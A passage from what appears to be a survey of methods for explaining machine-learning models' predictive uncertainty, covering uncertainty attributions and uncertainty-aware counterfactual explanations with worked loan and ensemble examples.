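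A full matrix is hard to read when there are many features, so Bley and colleagues consider two ways to reduce it to one score per feature. One keeps only the diagonal, whose entries are never negative. The other sums each feature's row, which splits every interaction equally between the two features involved. The row sums add up to the variance, but individual sums can be negative. At (2, 1), R's members predict 4 and 2, a variance of 1. The row sums are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The negative score makes sense because setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise the variance from 1 to 4.

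For linear models with a zero baseline, the row sums equal the scores that SHAP or Integrated Gradients would produce if run directly on the variance. In this case, the covariance method adds only the separation of single features from pairs.

Schiller and colleagues point out that the method requires an explainer that is linear in the prediction and whose scores add up correctly. It fails for LIME and for sampled versions of SHAP, because their explainer error would show up as variance even if all the members were identical. Scores that add up to the prediction minus a baseline, as SHAP's do, also miss disagreement among members about the general level of the outcome, because no feature is responsible for it. For example, two members that compute $x_1$ and $x_1+5$ have identical SHAP scores everywhere, so the covariance matrix is all zeros, but their predictions have a variance of 6.25.

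Bley and colleagues call their target predictive uncertainty, but the variance of the ensemble members' predictions is only the epistemic part of the total, as Gillis and Trappenberg describe for deep ensembles.

### Tables, faces and electricity prices

Bley and colleagues tested the method on seven regression datasets, with an ensemble of ten neural networks for each. They took the 100 test cases with the highest variance, replaced features one at a time in order of their scores, and tracked how quickly the variance fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the scores identified the features responsible sooner. They then repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout.

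Their preferred explanation method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers, dividing it among the units at each step. They also used the gradient multiplied by the input. The table shows the areas averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | Deep ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP scores, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
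| Covariance of LRP scores, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP run on the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Covariance of gradient × input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Covariance of gradient × input, row sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient × input run on the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients run on the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Plain gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

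The diagonal of the LRP covariance did best on average, though sampled Shapley values beat it on one dataset with the deep ensembles. Most of the advantage seems to come from leaving out the interactions. For gradient × input, the row sums scored almost the same as applying the method directly to the variance. This is expected because the two differ only by a factor of two in a ReLU network without bias terms.

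Bley and colleagues plausibly suggest that interactions are informative only close to the original case and become unreliable as more features change. But the test used only the highest-variance cases, so it could not reveal the diagonal's main weakness, which is reporting uncertainty where the members agree. A fairer test would include some cases like R at (1, 1).

Their second experiment tested whether the scores can show what is missing from the training data. They removed every photograph with eyeglasses from a set of celebrity photographs, then trained five image networks to classify the rest as male or female. Fine-tuning the networks on the removed photographs raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. Before fine-tuning, the uncertainty attributions for people with glasses concentrated on the glasses. Afterwards, the glasses' contribution fell substantially, and the same happened with hats.

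The scores fell when the researchers supplied the missing data, which is good evidence that the method can identify epistemic uncertainty. But this was a favourable case, because they analysed the 100 photographs for which fine-tuning had reduced the uncertainty most, and they knew in advance which feature to look for.

The third experiment shows why the interactions can be worth keeping. Ten networks trained on 2019 data predicted German electricity prices for the following day. When a storm brought very high wind production in February 2020, the networks disagreed strongly. The covariance matrix showed a large interaction around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. Bley and colleagues therefore examined the difference between demand and renewable production and found that the variance was higher when this difference was low.

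They interpret the variance as a model of price volatility. But volatility is randomness in the price, and the networks may have disagreed only because 2019 contained few storms like this one. The attribution correctly identifies the combination of features in either case, but it doesn't show whether another year of data would reduce the variance.

### Shapley values for entropy

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) starts from an example with two independent features, $X$ and $Z$, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome $Y$ has a normal distribution with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. SHAP explains the predicted mean, so it attributes everything to $X$ and nothing to $Z$, although $Z$ determines how precise any prediction can be.

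Their solution keeps the Shapley formula but changes $v(S)$, the value of knowing only the features in $S$. Instead of the expected output, they use the expected uncertainty:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[h(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Here $h$ is any estimate of the uncertainty at a complete input, such as the entropy of the predicted distribution. In the example, the entropy is $\log_2 Z$ plus a constant, and the average of $\log_2 Z$ is −1.44. So $Z$ gets a score of $\log_2 z+1.44$ bits, and $X$ always gets zero. The score is 0.44 when $z$ is 0.5, and −1.88 when $z$ is 0.1, because the outcome is then much easier to predict than average.

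Watson and colleagues also study another value function, $v(S)=H(Y\mid x_S)$, the uncertainty that remains when only the features in $S$ are known. Suppose the label always equals $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Learning $x_1$ removes one bit of uncertainty, so this function gives it a score of −1. The first function gives it 0, because no case is more uncertain than any other once all the features are known. The first function is better suited to explaining why a particular case is unusually uncertain, and they use it in their experiments. The second would require a separate forecast of $Y$ for every subset of the features.

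The method can explain either kind of uncertainty, depending on $h$. For epistemic uncertainty, $h$ is the mutual information, estimated from the trees of a forest or from dropout runs. Watson and colleagues applied this to pairs of handwritten digits that people often confuse. The upper loop of a 9 lowered the epistemic uncertainty about whether it was a 4, while an 8's odd angle and small lower loop raised the uncertainty about whether it was a 3. They checked these results only by eye.

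They also tested whether the scores can identify the source of a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs after training. They trained boosted trees on four small datasets, then added a little random noise to one feature in the test data. That feature received large scores in all four datasets. Computing the scores requires no labels, which is useful when outcomes arrive late. For instance, an advertiser may wait a week to learn whether someone who saw an advert bought the product.

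Some of the large scores were negative, so the disturbed feature sometimes made the model more confident. A search for shifts should therefore consider the size of a score as well as its sign. The noise rarely pushed values outside the range of the training data, so the test doesn't show how the scores behave for truly unfamiliar inputs.

The most precise results concern noise in the outcome. In simulated data with ten features, five determined the mean and the other five determined the variance. With 2,000 training records, the ordinary Shapley values clustered around zero for the variance features, and the uncertainty scores clustered around zero for the mean features. The researchers then deleted half the values at random from a set of 5,000 records and tried to rank the variance features above the others. The ranking scored 0.682, where 0.5 is chance. These results support using the method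 to explain aleatoric uncertainty, but there is much less evidence for its epistemic version.

Later work has extended the Shapley approach without filling this gap. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, apply it to forecasts with several connected outputs, such as the temperatures at noon and at 1 p.m. If each temperature is explained separately, a feature that affects only how closely the two are linked gets a score of zero. They therefore explain the joint entropy, which they divide into the uncertainty about noon and the uncertainty that remains about 1 p.m. once the noon temperature is known. Their scores do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguous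 phrases in a prompt. *EXPOSURE* (2026) explains the uncertainty of reinforcement-learning agents and lists its omission of epistemic uncertainty as a limitation.

### Tracing uncertainty back through a network

In *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) present UA-Backprop, a method for image classifiers. They argue that applying gradient methods directly to the uncertainty gives scattered, confusing maps, partly because uncertainty estimates and their gradients are often very small. UA-Backprop takes an image and an ensemble of networks and passes the mutual information backwards in three steps.

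The first step divides the epistemic uncertainty among the classes. If member $m$ gives class $c$ a probability of $p_{mc}$, and the members' average is $\bar p_c$, then the class receives

$$U_c=-\bar p_c\log_2\bar p_c+\frac1M\sum_m p_{mc}\log_2 p_{mc}$$

For the two members that gave the refused applicant repayment probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, "repays" and "defaults" each receive 0.46 of the total 0.92 bits. The second step passes these amounts to the networks' raw class scores, before their conversion into probabilities. The third step spreads each amount over the image, with more going to pixels that strongly affect that raw score. The weights at each stage are positive and add up to one, so the pixel scores are never negative and add up to the total uncertainty.

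The weak point is the third step, which depends on the pixels each network uses, not the pixels they disagree about. Suppose two networks' raw scores for some class are the members of Q. At (1, 1), the attributions have sizes 1 and 3 for the first network, and 1 and 1 for the second. Dividing the uncertainty in these proportions, with equal weight for each network, would give three-eighths of it to $x_1$, although the networks agree completely about $x_1$. Wang, Joshi and colleagues normalise the weights differently, but their formula also never gives a pixel zero weight. The covariance method correctly assigns none of the uncertainty to $x_1$.

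The main experiment used deep ensembles on four image datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers and two collections of small photographs. The researchers blurred the 2% or 5% of pixels with the highest epistemic scores and recorded the largest resulting fall in epistemic uncertainty. The average reduction was 60.7% for UA-Backprop, 58.1% for a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image, 55.9% for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 54.1% for the plain gradient.

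UA-Backprop had the highest average but ranked first in only one of the eight comparisons, while the blurred version of Integrated Gradients ranked first in five. UA-Backprop's advantages are its consistency and its need for only one backward pass through the ensemble.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used the maps to retrain networks on small samples of 500 to 4,000 images, weighting parts of each image by their uncertainty scores. This raised average accuracy from 48.8% to 51.4%. Maps from Integrated Gradients raised it to 50.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new method.

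### Explaining only the noise

Iversen and colleagues deliberately explain just the aleatoric part, by running an ordinary attribution method on a network's variance output. If the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, training minimises

$$\sum_i\left[\log\sigma_i^2+\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

For a given squared error, the expression is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals that error, so the variance output learns to predict the typical squared error. Training both outputs together from the start can be unstable, so the researchers first train the mean alone.

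To check whether the scores identify the right features, they generated data in which 70 features affected the mean and five others affected only the noise. When the noise depended on those five features in a simple way, the five features accounted for 75% of the total SHAP attribution for the variance output in the average case, compared with 7% if every feature had received an equal share. Their share fell to 44% when the dependence was more complicated. With a version of Watson and colleagues' method, which fits a separate model to the squared errors, their share was 31% in the simple setting and 26% in the more complicated one.

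The two approaches used different models to estimate the noise, so the comparison isn't purely between explanation methods. On aircraft control data with a simple noise pattern, the version of Watson and colleagues' method found 52% of the noise features on average, compared with 88% for the variance output. In a second test, with more complicated noise and fifty copies of each training record, both found 88%. Much of the difference may therefore come from how well each model learns the noise from limited data.

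The attribution also depends on the explanation method. Iversen and colleagues made images containing a white digit and a grey one. They drew each image's label from a distribution with the white digit as its mean and the grey digit as its standard deviation, so an ideal explanation of the variance would highlight only the grey digit. For the same output, LRP assigned 94% of its attribution to the grey digit, SHAP 54% and Integrated Gradients only 38%.

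Because the variance output comes from a single network, it has epistemic uncertainty of its own. In Q's training data, $x_2$ was always 0, so a network trained on those records would have no evidence about whether $x_2$ affects the noise. The score for $x_2$ could be high, low or zero, depending on how training happened to go. Scarce data also caused trouble in the experiment on 1,599 red wines, where disturbing the features scored as important barely changed how well the predicted variance tracked the actual errors.

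Iversen and colleagues recommend using their method alongside Bley and colleagues'. The two can be combined because an ensemble of networks with variance outputs provides both the aleatoric and the epistemic variance. For the hospital stay with an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 4, one set of scores could explain the aleatoric variance and a covariance matrix could explain the epistemic variance.

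### Features the model cannot reconstruct

A method for medical AI avoids ensembles altogether. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, start from the observation that a network trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. Their model has an encoder, which condenses the patient's data, and a predictor, which makes the diagnosis from the condensed version. They add a decoder that tries to recover the original data from the same condensed version. If it recovers the value $x_j$ as $\hat x_j$, the uncertainty is

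$$\sigma(x)=\sum_j|x_j-\hat x_j|\,\omega_j,\qquad \omega_j=\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k|\phi_k|}$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the feature's ordinary attribution, from a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Each term in the sum is one feature's uncertainty attribution. If the reconstruction errors for three features are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then their uncertainty attributions are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.04. The third feature's is low, even though the feature is poorly reconstructed, because it matters little to the diagnosis.

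The researchers call this egRUE and tested it on retinal scans, images of blood cells and two cancer-screening datasets. The total uncertainty scored between 0.79 and 0.93 at flagging wrong predictions, where 0.5 is chance. This was the best result on every dataset, with one tie. It also scored 0.98 at recognising unfamiliar images when tested on retinal scans from another source with diseases missing from the training data, while a deep ensemble scored 0.50. egRUE took 0.002 seconds per case, about a fifth of the ensemble's time.

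The evidence for the individual feature scores is weaker. On the colorectal cancer data, Wang, Duell and colleagues removed the features with the highest uncertainty scores and retrained the model. The retrained model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people with cancer above people without it, generally held up better with egRUE's scores than with unweighted reconstruction errors, but the researchers didn't compare the scores with those of an ensemble. They also prove that the uncertainty bounds the prediction error, but the proof assumes invertible layers, and an encoder that compresses its input isn't invertible.

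The uncertainty here is closest to epistemic, since reconstruction tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs, but the method uses no rival models, which can matter a lot. Suppose a model trained on Q's data gives $x_2$ a weight of zero because $x_2$ never varied. A decoder that has only seen zeros will probably reconstruct $x_2=1$ badly, which is a useful warning. But the ordinary attribution for $x_2$ is zero, so $\omega_2$ is also zero and the warning is lost. Wang, Duell and colleagues count it as an advantage that features irrelevant to the model get no uncertainty score. That is true if the data showed that the feature is irrelevant, but not if the data contained no information about it.

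### Acting on a high score

A lender who sees a high uncertainty score for an applicant's debt could check the figure, collect more data or pass the case to an underwriter, but even an accurate score doesn't show which of these is best. Schiller and colleagues warn that inaccurate attributions can mislead people making any of these decisions, and have proposed tests of whether a known increase in uncertainty shows up in the scores of the right features.

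Checking the input value usually takes the least effort, so it makes sense to do it first. Q's variance at a given input is $4x_2^2$, so if someone types 10 instead of 1 for $x_2$, that feature's score rises from 4 to 400. Collecting more training data would not correct the typing error.

Sometimes a feature's recorded value is correct but too crude. In one of Wang, Duell and colleagues' examples, a model wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man had lung cancer. The total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "Smoker", recorded as "Yes". The score didn't show what was wrong with that feature, but an oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much he smoked. More records with the same yes-or-no answer wouldn't provide that, so with the present features the uncertainty may be largely aleatoric.

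If the score reflects epistemic uncertainty, the right response is to collect more data of the right kind. For Q, that means records in which $x_2$ isn't zero, and for R, records in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. Because the data missing for R involves both features, there is reason to look at the interactions as well as the diagonal. In the motor insurance case, a high epistemic score for driving history could have prompted Grace to look for more records of new customers.

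If the score is aleatoric, Koenen and colleagues suggest hedging against the uncertainty, as a planner would with a naturally volatile input. The two kinds of score can lead to different choices. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies models that first predict recognisable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use these to predict a label. The concepts chosen for correction by epistemic uncertainty differed from those chosen by aleatoric uncertainty, and correcting each set had a different effect on the model's performance.

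The decision to defer should depend mainly on the total epistemic uncertainty, because R's diagonal scores are both 1 when the prediction's variance is zero, and a feature can account for 90% of an uncertainty too small to matter. When the total is high, Zhu and colleagues would withhold the ordinary explanation and say only that the model lacks training. An uncertainty attribution could make that message more useful by showing the underwriter which part of the application to examine first.

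## Counterfactuals that lower uncertainty or avoid it

An uncertainty attribution can trace a model's uncertainty to one feature of an input, but it doesn't show which value of that feature would lower the uncertainty. Counterfactuals can, and researchers have combined them with uncertainty estimates in three ways. CLUE searches for a change to the input that would lower the model's uncertainty. Other methods look for an ordinary counterfactual, one that reverses the decision, but only where the model's epistemic uncertainty is low. Calibrated Explanations attaches a probability interval to each counterfactual.

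The refused applicant can illustrate all three. Suppose nearly all past applicants had been in their jobs for about six years, so the data barely determine the effect of job tenure. The lender has an ensemble of two models that agree about income and debt. For each year in the job beyond six, one model adds 0.05 to the probability of repayment and the other subtracts 0.01. Their average is the earlier loan model, which adds 0.02. The applicant earns £30,000 and has ten years in the job, and approval still requires an average probability of 0.65.

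| Application | First member | Second member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Six years in the job | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Income of £45,000 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 17.5 years in the job | 0.995 | 0.305 | 0.65 |
| Income of £57,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

### A change that would make the model sure

In *Getting a CLUE* (2020), Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method designed to find the smallest realistic change to an input that would make a model confident. They use it only on the most uncertain cases, roughly a fifth of the test data, and explain the rest with ordinary attributions. Zhu and colleagues later proposed a similar rule based on the two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic.

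The method needs a second network, a variational autoencoder, trained on the same kind of data. Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an input. CLUE encodes the uncertain case $x_0$, then adjusts the code $z$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L(z)=\mathcal H\big(y\mid g(z)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert g(z)-x_0\rVert_1$$

Here $g(z)$ is the decoded input, $\mathcal H$ is the model's uncertainty about it, and the last term is its distance from the original, summed over features. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the decoded input closer to the original but leaves more uncertainty. The search follows the gradient for at most 35 steps and then decodes the final $z$. For tabular data, the display highlights every changed category and any number that moved by at least 15 percentile points.

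Antorán and colleagues tried the simpler method of adjusting the input directly, without an autoencoder. On a handwritten digit, a single step along the gradient made the network confident, but the change looked like random noise and even altered pixels that are blank in every digit. Searching among latent codes restricts the counterfactual to what the decoder can generate, and for the same kind of digit it produced a plausible numeral with a corrected lower half.

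The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal H$. For classifiers, $\mathcal H$ is usually the total entropy, which is 1 bit for our applicant and falls whenever the average prediction moves away from 0.50. Earning £15,000 more gives an average prediction of 0.65 and earning £15,000 less gives 0.35, so either change lowers the entropy to 0.93 bits. Both leave the disagreement between the members at 0.24. If $\mathcal H$ is the epistemic part alone, the search leads to six years in the job, where the members agree exactly.

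Changing an input to make the model more certain can also change its prediction. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) applied CLUE to uncertain images of the digit 4, and the network classified only 87% of the resulting images as a 4. CLUE's objective can include a term that penalises changes in the prediction, but Antorán and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments.

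*Getting a CLUE* tests its method by training a generative model on each of five real datasets and treating that model as the true source of the data. This makes it possible to check whether a counterfactual reduced real ambiguity or merely exploited a weakness of the network. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the network, not the data source, so the paper evaluates its reduction by measuring the fall in the network's prediction error. It combines this with the size of the change to the input into a score where 0 is ideal and a method that left every input unchanged would get about 0.71.

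On the epistemic version of this test, CLUE scored best of the three methods for wine ratings (0.01) and handwritten digits (0.26). Another method, which replaces selected features with likely values, did better than CLUE on law-school grades (0.36 against 0.52) and credit-card defaults (0.45 against 0.52). On the COMPAS data about reoffending, all three methods scored 0.71, no better than doing nothing. CLUE's success at reducing epistemic uncertainty therefore varies a lot between datasets. In a separate test, CLUE's examples helped people predict when a model would be uncertain.

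### What the autoencoder erases

CLUE shows the decoder's output rather than an edited copy of the original input, and a weak decoder smooths away whatever is unusual. Antorán and colleagues found that encoding and decoding uncertain digits with a small autoencoder, without any search, made the network much more confident. The resulting explanations highlighted features that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty. Larger autoencoders preserved more of the uncertainty and led to smaller changes.

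This is a particular problem for epistemic uncertainty because both the model and the autoencoder have had little training on rare inputs. An autoencoder trained on the lender's records might reconstruct everyone with about six years in the job, so our applicant's ten years would be replaced before the search began. Here the answer would be right by chance, since tenure is the source of the disagreement. But the autoencoder would also replace an unusual postcode with a more typical one, even if the ensemble ignored postcodes.

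A simple check would be to report the model's uncertainty for the original input, its plain reconstruction and the final counterfactual. If most of the drop comes from the reconstruction, the explanation may have more to do with the autoencoder than with the model. Antorán and colleagues suggest training the autoencoder on additional unlabelled data, which is often easy to get. That would help with applicants who are rare in the labelled records but common among all applicants, though not with those who are rare in both.

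### Several answers to one question

The uncertainty can have many low points, so CLUE's answer depends on where the search starts. Antorán and colleagues run the search several times, adding a little random noise to the starting code each time. The answers were very different for one person in the COMPAS data, a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. One run brought the model's uncertainty below the threshold by changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the prior conviction. Another did so by changing her to a man aged 25 to 45 with the same record. A further run changed her race and age but did not bring the uncertainty below the threshold.

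Random restarts offer little control over how far the counterfactuals are from the original. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, therefore confine every search to a ball of radius $\delta$ around the original code, and move the code back to the surface if a step takes it outside. On the eight most uncertain digits in a test set, larger balls gave more confident counterfactuals at greater distances. Small balls typically contained only one digit class, while larger ones might show that an ambiguous 7 is close to both a clear 7 and a clear 9. Showing both is a good explanation of an uncertain image, because a single counterfactual would show only one side of the ambiguity.

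Many of these answers turned out to be near-duplicates, so the researchers' next version, ∇-CLUE, searches for a whole set at once and rewards diversity. For two answers at a distance $d$ from each other, the reward is

$$D=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

which is 0 for identical answers, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 for answers far apart. In sets of ten, a stronger reward made the answers more varied with only a small increase in average uncertainty.

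Another variant, GLAM-CLUE, learns one shift in the latent code for a whole group, such as all uncertain 4s, instead of running a separate search for each image. Applying the shift takes about 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 4.7 seconds for CLUE, and the network classified 98% of the resulting images as a 4. It is less clearly a local explanation, though, because every uncertain 4 gets the same shift regardless of why the network was uncertain about it.

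None of these variants chooses between the answers. For our applicant, a diverse set based on total entropy could include both a higher and a lower income, and an underwriter would have to notice that neither addresses the lack of data about tenure.

### Changing the decision where the model is well informed

Most loan applicants care more about getting approved than about making the model confident. An ordinary counterfactual search can give them bad advice because it stops at the nearest approved point, even if there is no training data nearby. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) argue that counterfactuals should be realistic and unambiguous. They link realism to low epistemic uncertainty, which tends to be lower near the training data, and unambiguity to low aleatoric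 uncertainty, which is high where the classes overlap.

Their method needs an ensemble but no autoencoder. It minimises the members' average loss for the desired class $y'$:

$$-\frac1M\sum_m\log p_m(y'\mid x)$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it by a fixed amount and checks the ensemble's average confidence in the desired class. It stops when the confidence is high enough. A limit on how often each feature can change spreads the changes across more features, and the user can lock features that a person can't alter.

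The loss has no explicit uncertainty term, but Schut and colleagues prove that an input that minimises the loss also minimises the entropy. At the lowest possible loss, every ensemble member gives the desired class a probability of 1, so there is neither ambiguity nor disagreement.

Real searches stop before that point, so how well they rule out disagreement depends mostly on the confidence they require. In the loan example, earning £45,000 and staying in the job for 17.5 years both give an average of 0.65. The loss is lower for the higher income, 0.45 against 0.60 (using natural logarithms), because the logarithm heavily penalises the second member's 0.305 in the job-tenure case. But a search that stops at an average of 0.65 could accept either. If $M$ members average at least $\gamma$, the least confident member's value is at least $1-M(1-\gamma)$. For two members, that minimum is only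 0.30 when $\gamma=0.65$, but 0.98 when $\gamma=0.99$.

Schut and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that uses autoencoders. They scored realism by how well a network trained on the desired class could reconstruct each counterfactual, with lower scores being better. Their method scored 0.89 against the earlier method's 2.81 on breast cancer data, and 0.85 against 2.55 on Boston house prices. It also made changes about twice as large on both datasets, because it moves away from the decision boundary. The gap on the cancer data may be exaggerated, since the earlier method did worse there than its developers had reported. On digits, adding members to the ensemble improved realism up to about ten members.

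Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, penalise epistemic uncertainty directly throughout the search, and also penalise aleatoric uncertainty once the desired class is more likely than not. The delay makes sense because a path from one class to another usually has to cross a region where the classes overlap. They average the uncertainty over random points around the candidate, so that the counterfactual doesn't end up at the edge of a region of low epistemic uncertainty.

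Across nine tabular datasets, with ensembles of 20 networks, explicitly penalising epistemic uncertainty gave more plausible counterfactuals than just maximising the probability of the desired class. Without a distance penalty, however, the method produced counterfactuals that were far from the original and scored badly on plausibility, which the researchers measured partly by distance. Adding an ordinary distance penalty fixed much of this. CLUE, included for comparison, failed to find any counterfactual on some of the datasets, probably because its objective rewards certainty rather than a change of class.

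All of this assumes that the ensemble's members disagree where data are missing. Sokol and colleagues point out that a linear classifier grows more certain with distance from its decision boundary, even in a region with no data. A search for high confidence could therefore leave the region covered by the data and still appear to succeed.

### Counterfactuals that hold across models

Suppose our applicant takes the advice and raises their income to £45,000. By then the lender has replaced its ensemble with the second member alone, which fits the old records equally well. The second member outputs 0.53, and the lender refuses the application again. Waiting until they have been in the job for 17.5 years would be worse, because the second member's output falls from 0.38 to 0.305. An income of £57,000 would be enough for approval under both members, but it requires a raise of £27,000 instead of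 £15,000.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, search for the nearest counterfactual that works for every model in an approximate Rashomon set. Like Laberge and colleagues' set of good linear models, theirs is an ellipsoid around the best weights $\hat\theta$. The lowest score that any model in it gives to an input $x$ has a simple formula, so the requirement becomes

$$\hat\theta^\top x-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x^\top H^{-1}x}\;\ge\;t$$

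where $t$ is the score needed for approval, $\epsilon$ is the extra loss allowed, and $H$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The square root is a penalty for uncertainty about the model. In ensemble Q's training data, where $x_2$ was always 0, only a small regularisation term limits the weight of $x_2$. The penalty for moving $x_2$ away from 0 is therefore very large, and the search will rely on $x_1$ if it can. So this method avoids epistemic uncertainty without estimating it separately.

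For neural networks, the ellipsoid covers only the last layer's weights. Turbal and colleagues therefore also tested the counterfactuals on networks obtained in other ways, including by retraining with new random seeds and by making adversarial changes to the weights. On a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals remained valid for every network in both tests. With an earlier method, T:Rex, 83% remained valid after retraining and none after adversarial changes. In the adversarial test, ElliCE's counterfactuals were almost twice as far from the original applications as T:Rex's (5.06 against 2.77). On German credit data, however, 99% of T:Rex's counterfactuals remained valid in both tests, so ElliCE's extra protection doesn't always matter.

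Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much this protection reduces what an applicant can achieve, using the German data and 24 linear models of similar accuracy. At least half of the models had rejected each applicant, and each applicant could change their features by a total distance of 2 standard deviations.

| Requirement | Success rate |
|---|---|
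| A change that satisfies one model, averaged over models | 92.5% |
| A change for every model, possibly a different one each time | 64.4% |
| One change that satisfies every model | 57.2% |

Most of the drop in success occurs between the first two rows. For about a third of applicants, even advice tailored to each model failed on at least one of them. Requiring a single change that worked for all the models lowered success by only another seven percentage points. With a limit of 5 standard deviations, Jabbari's search found a common change for 99.7% of applicants, so the difficulty was mostly the size of the change required.

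The search alternates between finding a change and giving more weight to the models that the latest change satisfies least. It can therefore combine models as different as linear models, neural networks and decision trees. But it accounts only for the models on the list. On another loan dataset, Give Me Some Credit, its changes satisfied all 24 listed linear models in every case. When Jabbari drew 50 further models from an ellipsoid like ElliCE's, none of these changes satisfied all 50, while ElliCE's did so 99% of the time. The test favoured ElliCE, which is designed for that ellipsoid. Even so, on the German data with a limit of 5, ElliCE satisfied all 50 new models only 27% of the time, against 99% for Jabbari's method.

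Neither approach is consistently better. A counterfactual called "robust" because it works for every model tested may still fail for another model.

### An interval for each alternative

A lender could show uncertain alternatives with their uncertainty instead of avoiding them. Calibrated Explanations, a method from Löfström and colleagues, does this. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes an explanation as a calibrated prediction with an interval and a list of rules about the features, each with a weight that has its own interval. The method can also report the calibrated prediction and interval for other values of a feature.

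For classifiers, the intervals come from Venn-Abers calibration, which uses a set of cases held out from training. It adds the new case to this set twice, once as if the applicant had defaulted and once as if they had repaid. Each time, it fits a non-decreasing step function that converts scores into probabilities. The two resulting probabilities for the new case are the ends of the interval.

In the simplest case, $n$ calibration applicants have the same score as the new applicant, and $k$ of them repaid. The interval then runs from $k/(n+1)$ to $(k+1)/(n+1)$, so its width is $1/(n+1)$. Suppose the lender calibrates its ensemble's average score with the following records.

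| Application | Score | Calibration applicants with that score | Of whom repaid | Interval | Gap between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years in the job | 0.42 | 4 | 1 | 0.20–0.40 | 0 |
| As submitted | 0.50 | 9 | 5 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.24 |
| Income of £45,000 | 0.65 | 19 | 13 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.24 |
| 17.5 years in the job | 0.65 | 19 | 13 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.69 |
| Income of £57,000 | 0.77 | 24 | 19 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.24 |

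Löfström and colleagues also propose "ensured" explanations, which look for changes that narrow the interval, on the assumption that a narrower interval means less epistemic uncertainty. In the table, however, staying in the job for 17.5 years would count as an improvement because the interval halves, even though the gap between the members nearly triples. Going back to six years would count as worse because the interval doubles, even though the members then agree completely.

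The interval measures one kind of epistemic uncertainty, the lender's uncertainty about the repayment rate among people with a given score. More calibration data would narrow it. But the interval depends on the features only through the score, so two applicants with the same score always get the same interval, even if one is typical and the other is unlike anyone in the records. It also doesn't reflect disagreement between models about an unusual applicant. Calibrating separately for people with long tenure would help, because a group with only one calibration applicant gets an interval at least 0.5 wide, but the lender would first have to know that tenure was the problem.

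The interval is also easy to mistake for a 95% confidence interval. It is only 0.10 wide, yet with 5 repayments among 9 applicants, the standard error of the repayment rate is about 0.17. Venn-Abers guarantees that whichever end matches the true outcome is well calibrated on average, provided the new case comes from the same population as the calibration data. A hypothetical applicant with 17.5 years in the job might not come from that population.

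When the outcome is a number, Calibrated Explanations instead gives an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen level of confidence. The interval must also cover noise in the outcome, so it would not shrink to zero even with unlimited data, and its width is closer to predictive than to epistemic uncertainty. A user can still ask for the probability that the outcome falls below a threshold, which comes with its own interval.

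### Advice the applicant can't use

A counterfactual that lowers uncertainty can describe the model correctly but still be useless to the person. The lender's ensemble would agree if the applicant had spent six years in the job instead of ten. The applicant can't make that change, and wouldn't want to, because both members would then output 0.42 and the refusal would be certain. Similarly, the woman in the COMPAS data can't use the fact that the model's prediction would be certain for a younger man.

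A developer could still use a counterfactual that changes someone's sex and age. Antorán and colleagues suggest that explanations of uncertainty can help a data scientist find groups that are under-represented in the training data, and this counterfactual may point to one. It would be worth counting the records for older women before collecting more, because CLUE was minimising total entropy in that example and their outcomes might just be harder to predict.

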